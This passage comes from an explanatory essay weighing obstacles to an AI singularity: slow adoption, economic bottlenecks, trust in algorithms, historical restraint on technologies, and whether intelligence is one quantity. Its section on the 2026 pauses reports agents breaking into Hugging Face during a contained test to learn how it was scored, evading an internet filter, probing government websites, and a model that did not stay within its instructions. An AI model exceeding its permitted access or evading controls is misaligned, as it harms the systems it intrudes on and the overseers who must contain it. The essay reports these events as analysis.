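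Electricity was only part of the cause. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. David and Wright argue that higher wages, plentiful investment and electric power reinforced one another. If they are right, the forty years depended partly on events that had nothing to do with motors, so nobody can use that period to predict a timetable for AI.

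Other technologies had similar delays. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power did little for British productivity until after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were still a small share of the economy. Employers had to move workers into factories to use steam and reorganise their offices to use computers.

The comparison between AI and electric motors works well for how firms reorganise but poorly for how they replace buildings. A firm can try a chatbot on computers it already owns, for a monthly fee, and stop if it doesn't like the results. AI can also help with its own adoption by rewriting old software or training staff, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign factories. Both differences suggest that AI will take less than forty years to spread, but not that it will take as little as two.

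### Trust in a machine's judgement

People may also refuse good advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five experiments. In some, participants used application files to predict how well business students would do, and a statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, some had seen how the model performed, some how a person performed, and the rest both or neither.

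People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In the first experiment, about 200 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then change their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. On average, the first group moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice, and the second group moved theirs 30%.

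These results are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Experienced forecasters took less of the algorithm's advice than amateurs did and were less accurate as a result, which matters because experienced professionals often decide whether an organisation adopts a tool. However, Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, which designers can allow.

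In experiments with language models, people have trusted the models too little in some settings and too much in others. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 3,308 Americans, who read advice on personal and social problems. Participants rated an author as less competent if they knew it was an AI system, but they were just as willing to follow the advice.

Doctors seem harder to help. In a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked through written case histories. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 made little use of its better judgement, though some may not have known how to prompt it.

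Management consultants made the opposite mistake and relied on AI too much. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave consultants a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to produce a plausible wrong answer. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the answer right than those without it.

Distrust therefore seems to slow the adoption of AI only weakly and unevenly. These experiments all used models that are now old, but more reliable models should earn more trust, since visible mistakes are what put people off. Professionals who are accountable for the result have a better reason for caution, which will remain as long as the law holds a person responsible.

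### What the adoption figures measure

The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they used AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% by July 2026, figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discusses in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half a percentage point a month, it would take until early 2031 for half of firms to use AI. But technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, and the survey counts all firms equally, regardless of their size or how much they use AI. A corner shop where one person uses a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs on AI.

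Consumers have been much quicker to take up AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its release, and has since grown to about 1.2 billion weekly users. That growth weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that the initial surge was curiosity, which they based on the number of users only doubling over the following year. Their other objection, that "deployment is not diffusion", is stronger. A company can give a billion people access to a new model overnight, but access is weak evidence of how long people use it or for what.

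Hours of use are a better measure of adoption. Narayanan's slides cite figures from the early years of chatbots, when about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%. Those figures imply that an hour with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it, but the gain across the economy was small because AI assisted with so few hours. A sevenfold rise in those hours would have the same effect as a sevenfold rise in the gain per hour, so wider use of existing models could raise productivity as much as better models would.

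The kind of use matters as well. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Even intensive use may add little to what customers receive. Programmers took up AI earlier than almost any other profession. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised their coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

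If both percentages describe the same developers, they fit Amdahl's law with coding making up a little over a third of the work needed for a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to publish it. Downloads are slower still to increase because people have limited time for new software. But releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a developer might use the extra code to improve one product instead of launching several.

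### Why the slow parts of an economy matter more as the rest speeds up

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks such bottlenecks will dominate. He told *The Economist* that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else hold it back. His examples include energy, regulation, "human stupidity" and "institutional sluggishness". Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) reprints his remarks.

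In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen added up the parts of the American economy that he expects to use AI badly. He guessed that government consumption makes up 18% of the economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6% or 7%. With charities and other non-profits, that comes to about half. A restaurant that falls behind its rivals closes, but a school district or public hospital usually doesn't. Cowen thinks replacing such organisations would take about 30 years.

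Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. His estimate does not rest on pessimism about the models themselves. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he repeated the estimate in a 2026 keynote, saying that human bottlenecks would limit growth to about 2.5%, up from about 2%. After 30 years of growth at 2.5%, an economy would be about 16% larger than if it had grown at 2%.

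Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from a similar list but reaches a very different forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists human constraints among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's willingness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back.

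Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because he thinks a sufficiently intelligent system will gradually find ways around most obstacles. That is a tenfold speed-up, the most that Amdahl's law allows if a tenth of the work stays at its old pace. Cowen and Amodei disagree more about how many obstacles intelligence can get around than about which obstacles exist. They also forecast different things. A country could make ten years of medical discoveries in one year and still have slow hospitals.

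#### The arithmetic of hard-to-replace tasks

Cowen's argument relies on what economists call the cost disease. When some industries become more productive, wages rise across the economy, and industries that haven't improved must raise pay too. Their services become relatively expensive and take up a larger share of people's spending.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built this into a model of automation. Output comes from many tasks, and a plentiful supply of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that AI does half the work and people do half, with equal weight, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The formula is then

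output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

where A is the amount of AI work and H is the amount of human work. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1 as well. If AI work grows tenfold and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.82. If AI work grows a thousandfold, output rises to 1.998. Unlimited AI only doubles it.

The formula also produces the cost disease. After the tenfold increase, AI work accounts for only 9% of the value of output, down from half, because it has become so cheap. People earn the other 91%.

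A doubling over 30 years would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, several times Cowen's estimate. Under these assumptions, growth could rise from 2% to 20% for only a little over four years before the whole gain was used up and growth fell back.

The assumptions are strict, however. As with researchers and chips inside a laboratory, a higher elasticity raises the ceiling a great deal, and nobody has measured it for tasks that AI has yet to take over. The amount of human work on the remaining tasks could also grow. If people did every task at first, and AI then took over half of them, the people it replaced could move to the other half, doubling the number of people working on it. Output could then rise fourfold.

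The most important assumption is that the list of human tasks never gets shorter. If AI labour were already unlimited, AI took over 5% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the displaced people moved into the rest, output could keep growing at about 11% a year. If AI took over the last task, this ceiling would disappear. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links", and the speed of growth depends on how fast AI can take them over.

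In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, the researchers Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy debate whether AI will lead to explosive growth. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of tasks that people now do, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Ten years of 20% annual growth would equal about 90 years of progress at the twentieth-century rate of 2%. Automating the vast majority of tasks still leaves some that could hold back the rest, and much of the disagreement about growth is over how much those remaining tasks matter.

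#### Services that people want from people

People may keep doing some tasks even if machines can do them perfectly well. Computers have played better chess than any person since the late 1990s, but spectators still follow human tournaments. Patients may want a human nurse, and parents may want a human teacher. An AI system, however capable, is not a substitute when the customer is paying for a person's attention.

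If this preference lasted, part of the economy would stay at human speed. In the formula above, if people did a tenth of the work instead of half and that tenth never changed, unlimited AI would raise output tenfold. As other goods became cheap, most spending would go to human company and care. Measured growth would slow, but this would hardly be a failure, since people would be spending their money on what they wanted most.

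It is unclear how strong these preferences are. People who say they want a human may change their minds when the machine costs a hundredth as much, and children who grow up with AI tutors may not share their parents' tastes. Radiology shows how hard it is to predict which jobs will remain. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, and said hospitals should stop training them. Narayanan's slides cite projections that the profession will grow for decades. He could find no specific ability at which radiologists are known to beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Patients' wishes may explain part of this, as may the law, the need for somebody to take responsibility, and the greater demand for scans when each one is cheaper to read.

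### Ways around the slow parts

New firms can adopt AI faster than old ones because they have no old routines to protect and no staff to retrain. They can give AI the work from the beginning and hire people only where they are still needed. Electrification happened partly in this way, when the investment boom of the 1920s paid for new factories that had never had a steam engine. Competition then pushes older firms to copy the new ones or close.

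This works best in software, marketing or finance, where customers can change supplier quickly. It works badly in the half of the economy that Cowen worries about, where competition rarely destroys organisations. Nobody can found a rival tax office, and a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one. His 30 years is only a guess, but it is about organisations like these.

Firms can also redesign work around AI. Factories benefited from electric motors when engineers rearranged the buildings around them. An office could similarly let AI handle routine cases from start to finish, while people look only at the unusual ones. That would remove many of the delays from having a person approve every step. Modern AI agents can use the same websites and programs as people, so a firm doesn't always have to rebuild its systems first. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor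 maker John Deere to help them fit AI into their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will be enough. They argue that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is a regulation or some other outside constraint. They add that competition can cancel out the gains in law and scientific research. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, both have twice as many to read and neither is better off.

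The price of human work gives companies an incentive to overcome these obstacles. Genewein and colleagues note that tasks which still need people would become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. In the example above, where human work makes up 91% of the value of output, almost all the money to be made from further automation is in the tasks that AI can't yet do. The incentive is much weaker where the law requires a person to do the task, because a company that solves the technical problem still can't sell the solution.

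### Does slow use slow the technology?

Slow adoption limits a singularity only if it also slows AI research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the main point on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In the scenario, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to require repeated exchanges between research and real-world use.

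Narayanan argues that AI systems now have to learn by doing, because developers have already learned most of what they can from text on the internet. Self-driving cars took decades because engineers had to put them on roads, see what went wrong and improve them before the cars could safely drive more. If every skill worked like driving, slow adoption would leave researchers with too little of this experience to learn from.

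But many skills do not depend on practice in the world. A computer can check an AI system's answers to millions of programming or mathematics problems, and the software loop that Eth and Davidson describe can run without customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while the effects on everything else remain small. Slow adoption is more likely to delay skills that do depend on practice in the world, such as running a business or caring for patients.

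A past forecast also offers some support for treating capability and use separately. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded the latter. One forecast proves little, but this pattern is what one would expect if capability followed a steadier path than use.

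Researchers may even take up AI before most other workers do. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, describe generative AI as both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an invention that makes inventing easier, like the microscope. They expect the wider economy to take a long time to absorb it. But research could benefit sooner, just as scientists could make discoveries with microscopes long before most people had used one.

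Money connects the two more firmly. Cunningham and colleagues include a second loop in which AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data. Slow adoption weakens that loop but doesn't stop it, because a lab can earn a great deal from a minority of heavy users, and investors can pay for chips years before most firms have changed how they work.

AI could spread slowly and still have very large effects in the end. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. On the evidence so far, slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will transform within a few years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI capability will accelerate, unless laboratories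 turn out to need experience or money that only widespread use can give them.

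## Could people choose not to build it?

Slow adopters are at least willing to use AI. A refusal to build more capable systems would act directly on the research.

Chalmers allows for this by making an exception for what he calls defeaters. He assumes that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. People who can build more intelligent systems might therefore not do so because they lack the motive (a motivational defeater) or because something like a war or an energy shortage prevents them (a situational defeater).

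The motive to build more capable AI can fail at any stage. Most people may lose the desire to build human-level AI as it comes closer, or a government may use laws, money or armed force against those who still want to. Later, designers might make AI systems unwilling to create successors, or a system might work out that a more capable successor would not serve its interests. A single system that greatly valued creating better ones could overcome these obstacles if it were the first of its kind, but existing systems might be able to stop it if it came later.

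Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he gives no probability and thinks it "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters at all. He also isn't sure that anyone could prevent the research indefinitely. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to stop it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to reach a singularity first.

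A refusal has to last a long time to defeat Chalmers's argument, which allows centuries for the first step alone. If a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has about an even chance of lasting 34 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. But even a ban that eventually fails can limit how fast a singularity happens, since 34 years would be a long delay to somebody who expects superintelligence by 2030.

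### Obedient tools

In his 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross argues that a ban will be unnecessary because hardly anybody will want the product.

1. The route to superintelligence passes through AI that is equivalent to a human.
2. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and it lasted because it helped our ancestors to survive.
3. People who pay for a machine want work from it. They have no use for laziness, moods or a will of its own.
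4. They will therefore build machines that understand requests and carry out human-like tasks, and leave out the rest of the human mind.

Such machines would not want to make themselves more intelligent. Stross expects "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He also argues that switching off a conscious program might be murder, so society might restrict research on conscious machines as it restricts research on human embryos.

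The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that most thoughtful believers in a singularity probably agree that designers will make AI helpful and leave out human failings. That prediction has little bearing on when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve or how fast the economy will then grow.

Hanson's reply seems right. The loop in Good's argument needs machines that are good at designing machines, whether or not they want to design any. An AI laboratory is a buyer too, and the obedient tool it would most like to own is one that does AI research on request. The ethical obstacle wouldn't prevent this either, because rules about conscious machines would not apply to a research tool that wasn't conscious. Stross's argument works better against the fear that a machine will improve itself against its owner's wishes, although that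 depends on designers being able to make machines obedient.

### Disaster first

The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that people will have the chance to decide. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), he argues that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, a singularity would already have happened, and that this would be bad news for us.

The argument, as Chalmers summarises it in a reply to his critics, relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that we may live in a computer simulation. A superintelligent civilisation could run so many simulated worlds that simulated people would far outnumber everyone else, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would not want us to build a superintelligence that could threaten them, so they would probably destroy us before we did.

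Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's idea but thinks Prinz misuses it. Scientists often leave simulations running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. Superintelligent beings might run millions of worlds this way without watching them, and could probably seal them well enough to have little to fear from what happened inside. Both sides are guessing at the motives of hypothetical beings, so the exchange gives little reason to expect a disaster this century.

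Prinz also suggests that disease, environmental destruction or weapons will wipe us out before a singularity. Chalmers accepts that they might, since his conclusion already makes an exception for catastrophes. But to prevent a singularity directly, a catastrophe would have to end AI research everywhere and permanently. A smaller disaster is more likely to prevent one by changing what people want.

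### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, lists technologies that she thinks people slowed drastically over safety or ethics. She uses these examples to dispute the common assumption that somebody will always build a valuable technology in the end. Her list includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, fracking, human cloning, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

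Grace thinks economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people suppose, even where nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. Such a collection can show that restraint happens, but not how often attempts at it succeed, because nobody has a comparable count of failed attempts. It probably also misses many cases, because technologies that were never built leave few records.

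#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is one of the better-studied cases of restraint, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains how restraint led to more restraint. Reactors spread from the 1950s and at first got cheaper the way new technologies usually do, with each doubling of total capacity cutting the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. If that fraction were 20%, ten doublings would cut the cost by almost 90%.

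From about 1970, public opposition and regulation made nuclear reactors more expensive, so companies built fewer of them. Engineers had fewer chances to try out designs and learn how to build cheaply and safely. Costs stayed high, which further discouraged construction. AI Impacts estimates that American safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold.

Opposition to nuclear power began locally and grew into national movements. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three turning points: the cancellation of the Bodega Bay plant in California in 1964; an Italian referendum in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident; and Germany's decision in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident, to shut down its reactors. Much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to have no reactors, rather than to design them more responsibly.

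AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries give up billions or tens of billions of dollars a year to avoid nuclear power, and accept thousands or tens of thousands of extra deaths. So people can choose caution even when it means losing a lot of money and many lives.

But not every country rejected nuclear power. Italy banned it, while neighbouring France embraced it. Local decisions like Italy's left the world with fewer reactors, and similar decisions could reduce the number of AI laboratories, but one laboratory might be enough to produce a singularity.

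### Why restraint held

Nuclear power was easy to police because nobody can build a power station in secret. Regulators can inspect the site years before it produces electricity. They also have more reason to refuse permission than to grant it, since they take the blame for an accident but get little credit for cheap power.

Cheating would also have brought little reward. Much of the benefit of a reactor is cleaner air, which its owner can't charge for, and a country that burns coal instead doesn't give its rivals a decisive advantage. AI Impacts finds it unclear who was tempted, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

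Restraint is also easier when few people have to agree. Geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter global warming, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have nevertheless blocked even small experiments. The field was small enough for a few respected scientists to influence the rest, which made the taboo on the subject strong but also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in two years, though nobody has yet used the technology on a large scale.

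AI only partly meets these conditions. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres that are easy to find. But AI Impacts points out that an inspector may be unable to tell whether a data centre is training a new AI or updating a search engine. The field is also much larger and older than geoengineering was when the taboo against it formed, and many people have already built careers in AI.

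The number of possible builders will probably grow as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 400 in five years. At that rate, a law that capped the computing power used in training would have to lower the cap by two thirds a year to keep blocking the same systems.

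The biggest obstacle to an agreement not to build AI is how much someone could gain by breaking it. AI's owners can charge for most of what it does, and governments expect it to bring military power.

A ban on AI might also have to be closer to perfect than earlier bans. Two badly run reactors are about twice as bad as one, so a policy that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm. But one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Grace notes that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement, although it could make them more competitive. One scientist in China edited the genes of babies anyway, and the authorities imprisoned him. The norm survived because his experiment didn't make the next one easier for everyone else. But a laboratory that broke a ban on recursive self-improvement might gain a lead that nobody else could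 close.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested AI companies' willingness to hold back. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be a contained test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had built them to be wilful, so the attack is also evidence against Stross's confidence that AI will serve people as a hand does.

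OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their own work. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's summer pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers a broader pause at OpenAI in September. Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

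| Company | What it stopped | How long the pause lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | At least ten days, ending on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with software tools | From late September, with no end date set |

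The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its instructions.

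If some measure of capability doubles every four months, a complete stop of two weeks leaves it about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a stop of a year leaves it at an eighth of what it would have been. The figure for a year overstates the effect if chip factories keep working, because a laboratory that resumed after a year could train on far more chips and make up some of the lost progress.

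The short pauses stopped only part of each company's work, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its second pause ended. The pauses show that companies will slow down somewhat when they fear their systems or could be blamed for them. This fits Grace's argument that nobody has a reason to build a machine they believe will harm them. But the companies stopped in order to fix their safeguards and carry on. For a motivational defeater, they or somebody with power over them would have to stop wanting the next model. In February, Anthropic had dropped a broader pledge to pause.

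### From pauses to agreements

Longer restraint would need rivals to act together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment and agreed that the industry should pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Evaluators can warn a company that a system is dangerous, but they slow development only if the company acts on the warning.

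On 29 September President Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its rules are about how companies check their systems, so a company could follow all of them while building as fast as before. Trump vowed at the same time never to "stifle" AI.

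Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks. This may matter more in the long run, because the West Point cadets gave fear of a foreign rival as their reason for carrying on. But an incident channel is much less than an agreement to stop.

The public appears more cautious than its leaders. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute chose the questions, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to hold an opinion about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

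Opposing data centres takes more effort and has had more practical effect. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns in the United States, reported in 2025 that residents had helped to block $18 billion of projects and delay another $46 billion. People mostly object to noise, electricity prices and water use. These objections can still stop a company from getting planning permission, and the movement against nuclear power also began with local disputes. But a developer who loses one site can often build at another. Four large technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, so the opposition would have to grow much larger to limit total spending.

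On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI and heard from witnesses from AI laboratories and people who had recently left them. A city can't regulate a training run in another state, but it can help turn scattered local objections into a national cause. This happened with nuclear power, though it took years.

### The motives that push the other way

Human traits other than caution also affect the decision. Grace lists several attractions of building AI, including the pleasure of figuring out how minds work and the hope of a very long and happy life. Somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to want it within a few decades, because they could die during a delay that would hardly matter to later generations.

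Even fear can speed up research. The physicist Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb, so he organised scientists to keep their nuclear research from reaching Germany and helped persuade the American government to start work on its own bomb. People who fear AI may likewise decide that the safest course is to build it before somebody worse does.

A reader called Simon made a blunter objection in the comments on Stross's essay. He said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-interested AI tomorrow if they could, whatever the consequences.

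Simple arithmetic supports Simon's worry. Suppose ten organisations can build the next generation of AI, and each has a 1% chance of breaking a ban in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey the ban for a decade is 37%. With a hundred such organisations, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. These figures are only an illustration, because real organisations watch one another. Harsh punishment of the first offender could deter the rest, or the first breach could persuade everyone else to follow.

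A determined builder also needs chips, money and talented colleagues. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on regulation, argues that countries which flout international rules rarely attract innovators, and that preventing people from inventing a technology is much easier than preventing others from copying it. If so, a ban in the few countries that lead AI research could remain effective for a long time despite builders elsewhere, provided it came before the crucial invention. A later ban would have to stop people from copying something they already knew would work.

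Grace warns against treating every force, however weak, as unlimited. A ban that somebody will eventually break may still delay AI by decades, and the wish to build AI may not outweigh the consequences of defying a government. One determined builder is enough to defeat a permanent ban eventually, but doing so soon would take enormous resources. That barrier weakens each year as training gets cheaper.

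### Braking late

Even people who want to stop in time may misjudge how much time they have. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers and graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to extend the pattern by intuition. Often two thirds of them gave an answer below a tenth of the correct value, and faster growth made the errors worse. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

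This could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a country wants to halt research before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work. AI can now complete 20-hour tasks, up from 2.5 hours a year ago, so the length of task it can complete has doubled every four months. Someone who expects the same gain of 17.5 hours every year would think the country has eight years to prepare, but if the doublings continue, it has one year.

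The finding applies more to voters and legislators than to the people who run AI laboratories, who can calculate a trend instead of guessing it. Someone who has learned to distrust their intuition may also make the opposite mistake, extending an exponential curve just as it is about to flatten and calling for a halt decades too early.

But people have rarely stopped building a technology because of a forecast. The pauses of 2026 came after agents had escaped their limits, and opposition to nuclear power hardened after accidents. A company can respond to an accident within days, while governments usually need years. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review. Those rules don't forbid building more capable systems, but a law that did could easily take as long. If capability doubled every four months,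 it would grow about sixteenfold in that time.

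## Is intelligence one thing that can keep increasing?

Intelligence can only double if it is a quantity. People who predict an intelligence explosion assume that it is, and several critics deny it. Their objection has four steps.

1. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence.
2. Intelligence can only rise if it comes in amounts, so that one system can have more of it than another.
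3. But "intelligence" is a name for many different abilities, which no common scale can put in order.
4. So "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning, and there is nothing to explode.

The conclusion allows any particular ability to improve, even very quickly. It rules out only a rise in intelligence as a whole.

### The missing ladder

Kelly (2017), the critic of "thinkism", made the best-known version of this objection. He argues that people wrongly picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses at the high end and plenty of room beyond. He asks how anyone would rank animals as different as a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. No existing measurement could do it. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could, but it does poorly at other mental tasks.

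Kelly expects AI to develop into many strange kinds of mind, much as new animal forms multiplied in the Cambrian explosion about 540 million years ago. He also thinks every design involves trade-offs. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group outdo people at every physical feat, but no single machine outdoes an average person at all of them.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo similarly argues that a program written for one job usually beats a general program at that job, so he expects specialised software to outcompete any general intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complains that Chalmers never properly defines his central terms. Chalmers does define AI+ and AI++, but only by comparing their intelligence with a human's, and he relies largely on intuition for what intelligence itself means.

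The objection is weakest where it moves from the third step to the fourth. Kelly's animals are hard to rank because each beats the others at something. But if one system is at least as good as another at every task, and better at some, it is more capable on any reasonable scale. It would therefore make sense to call a machine that outdid people at everything "more intelligent than people". Kelly doubts that anyone will build such a machine, but that is a forecast about engineering and doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligence".

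Kelly also argues that nothing physical is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit, and he asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. People clearly aren't at the maximum in chess, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence in general. A limit far above human intelligence would make little difference to how fast AI improves this century.

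### Turning many abilities into one number

Definitions of intelligence in AI research combine results on different tasks into one score, the way decathlon officials convert results in ten events into points to rank athletes. Different conversion tables would sometimes produce a different winner, but decathletes can still improve.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, which is roughly how well a system achieves its goals in many kinds of situation, relative to the resources it uses. A chess program scores badly because it can do only one thing, as does a program that tries every possible answer, because it wastes resources.

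Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything the agent has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
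- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
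- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

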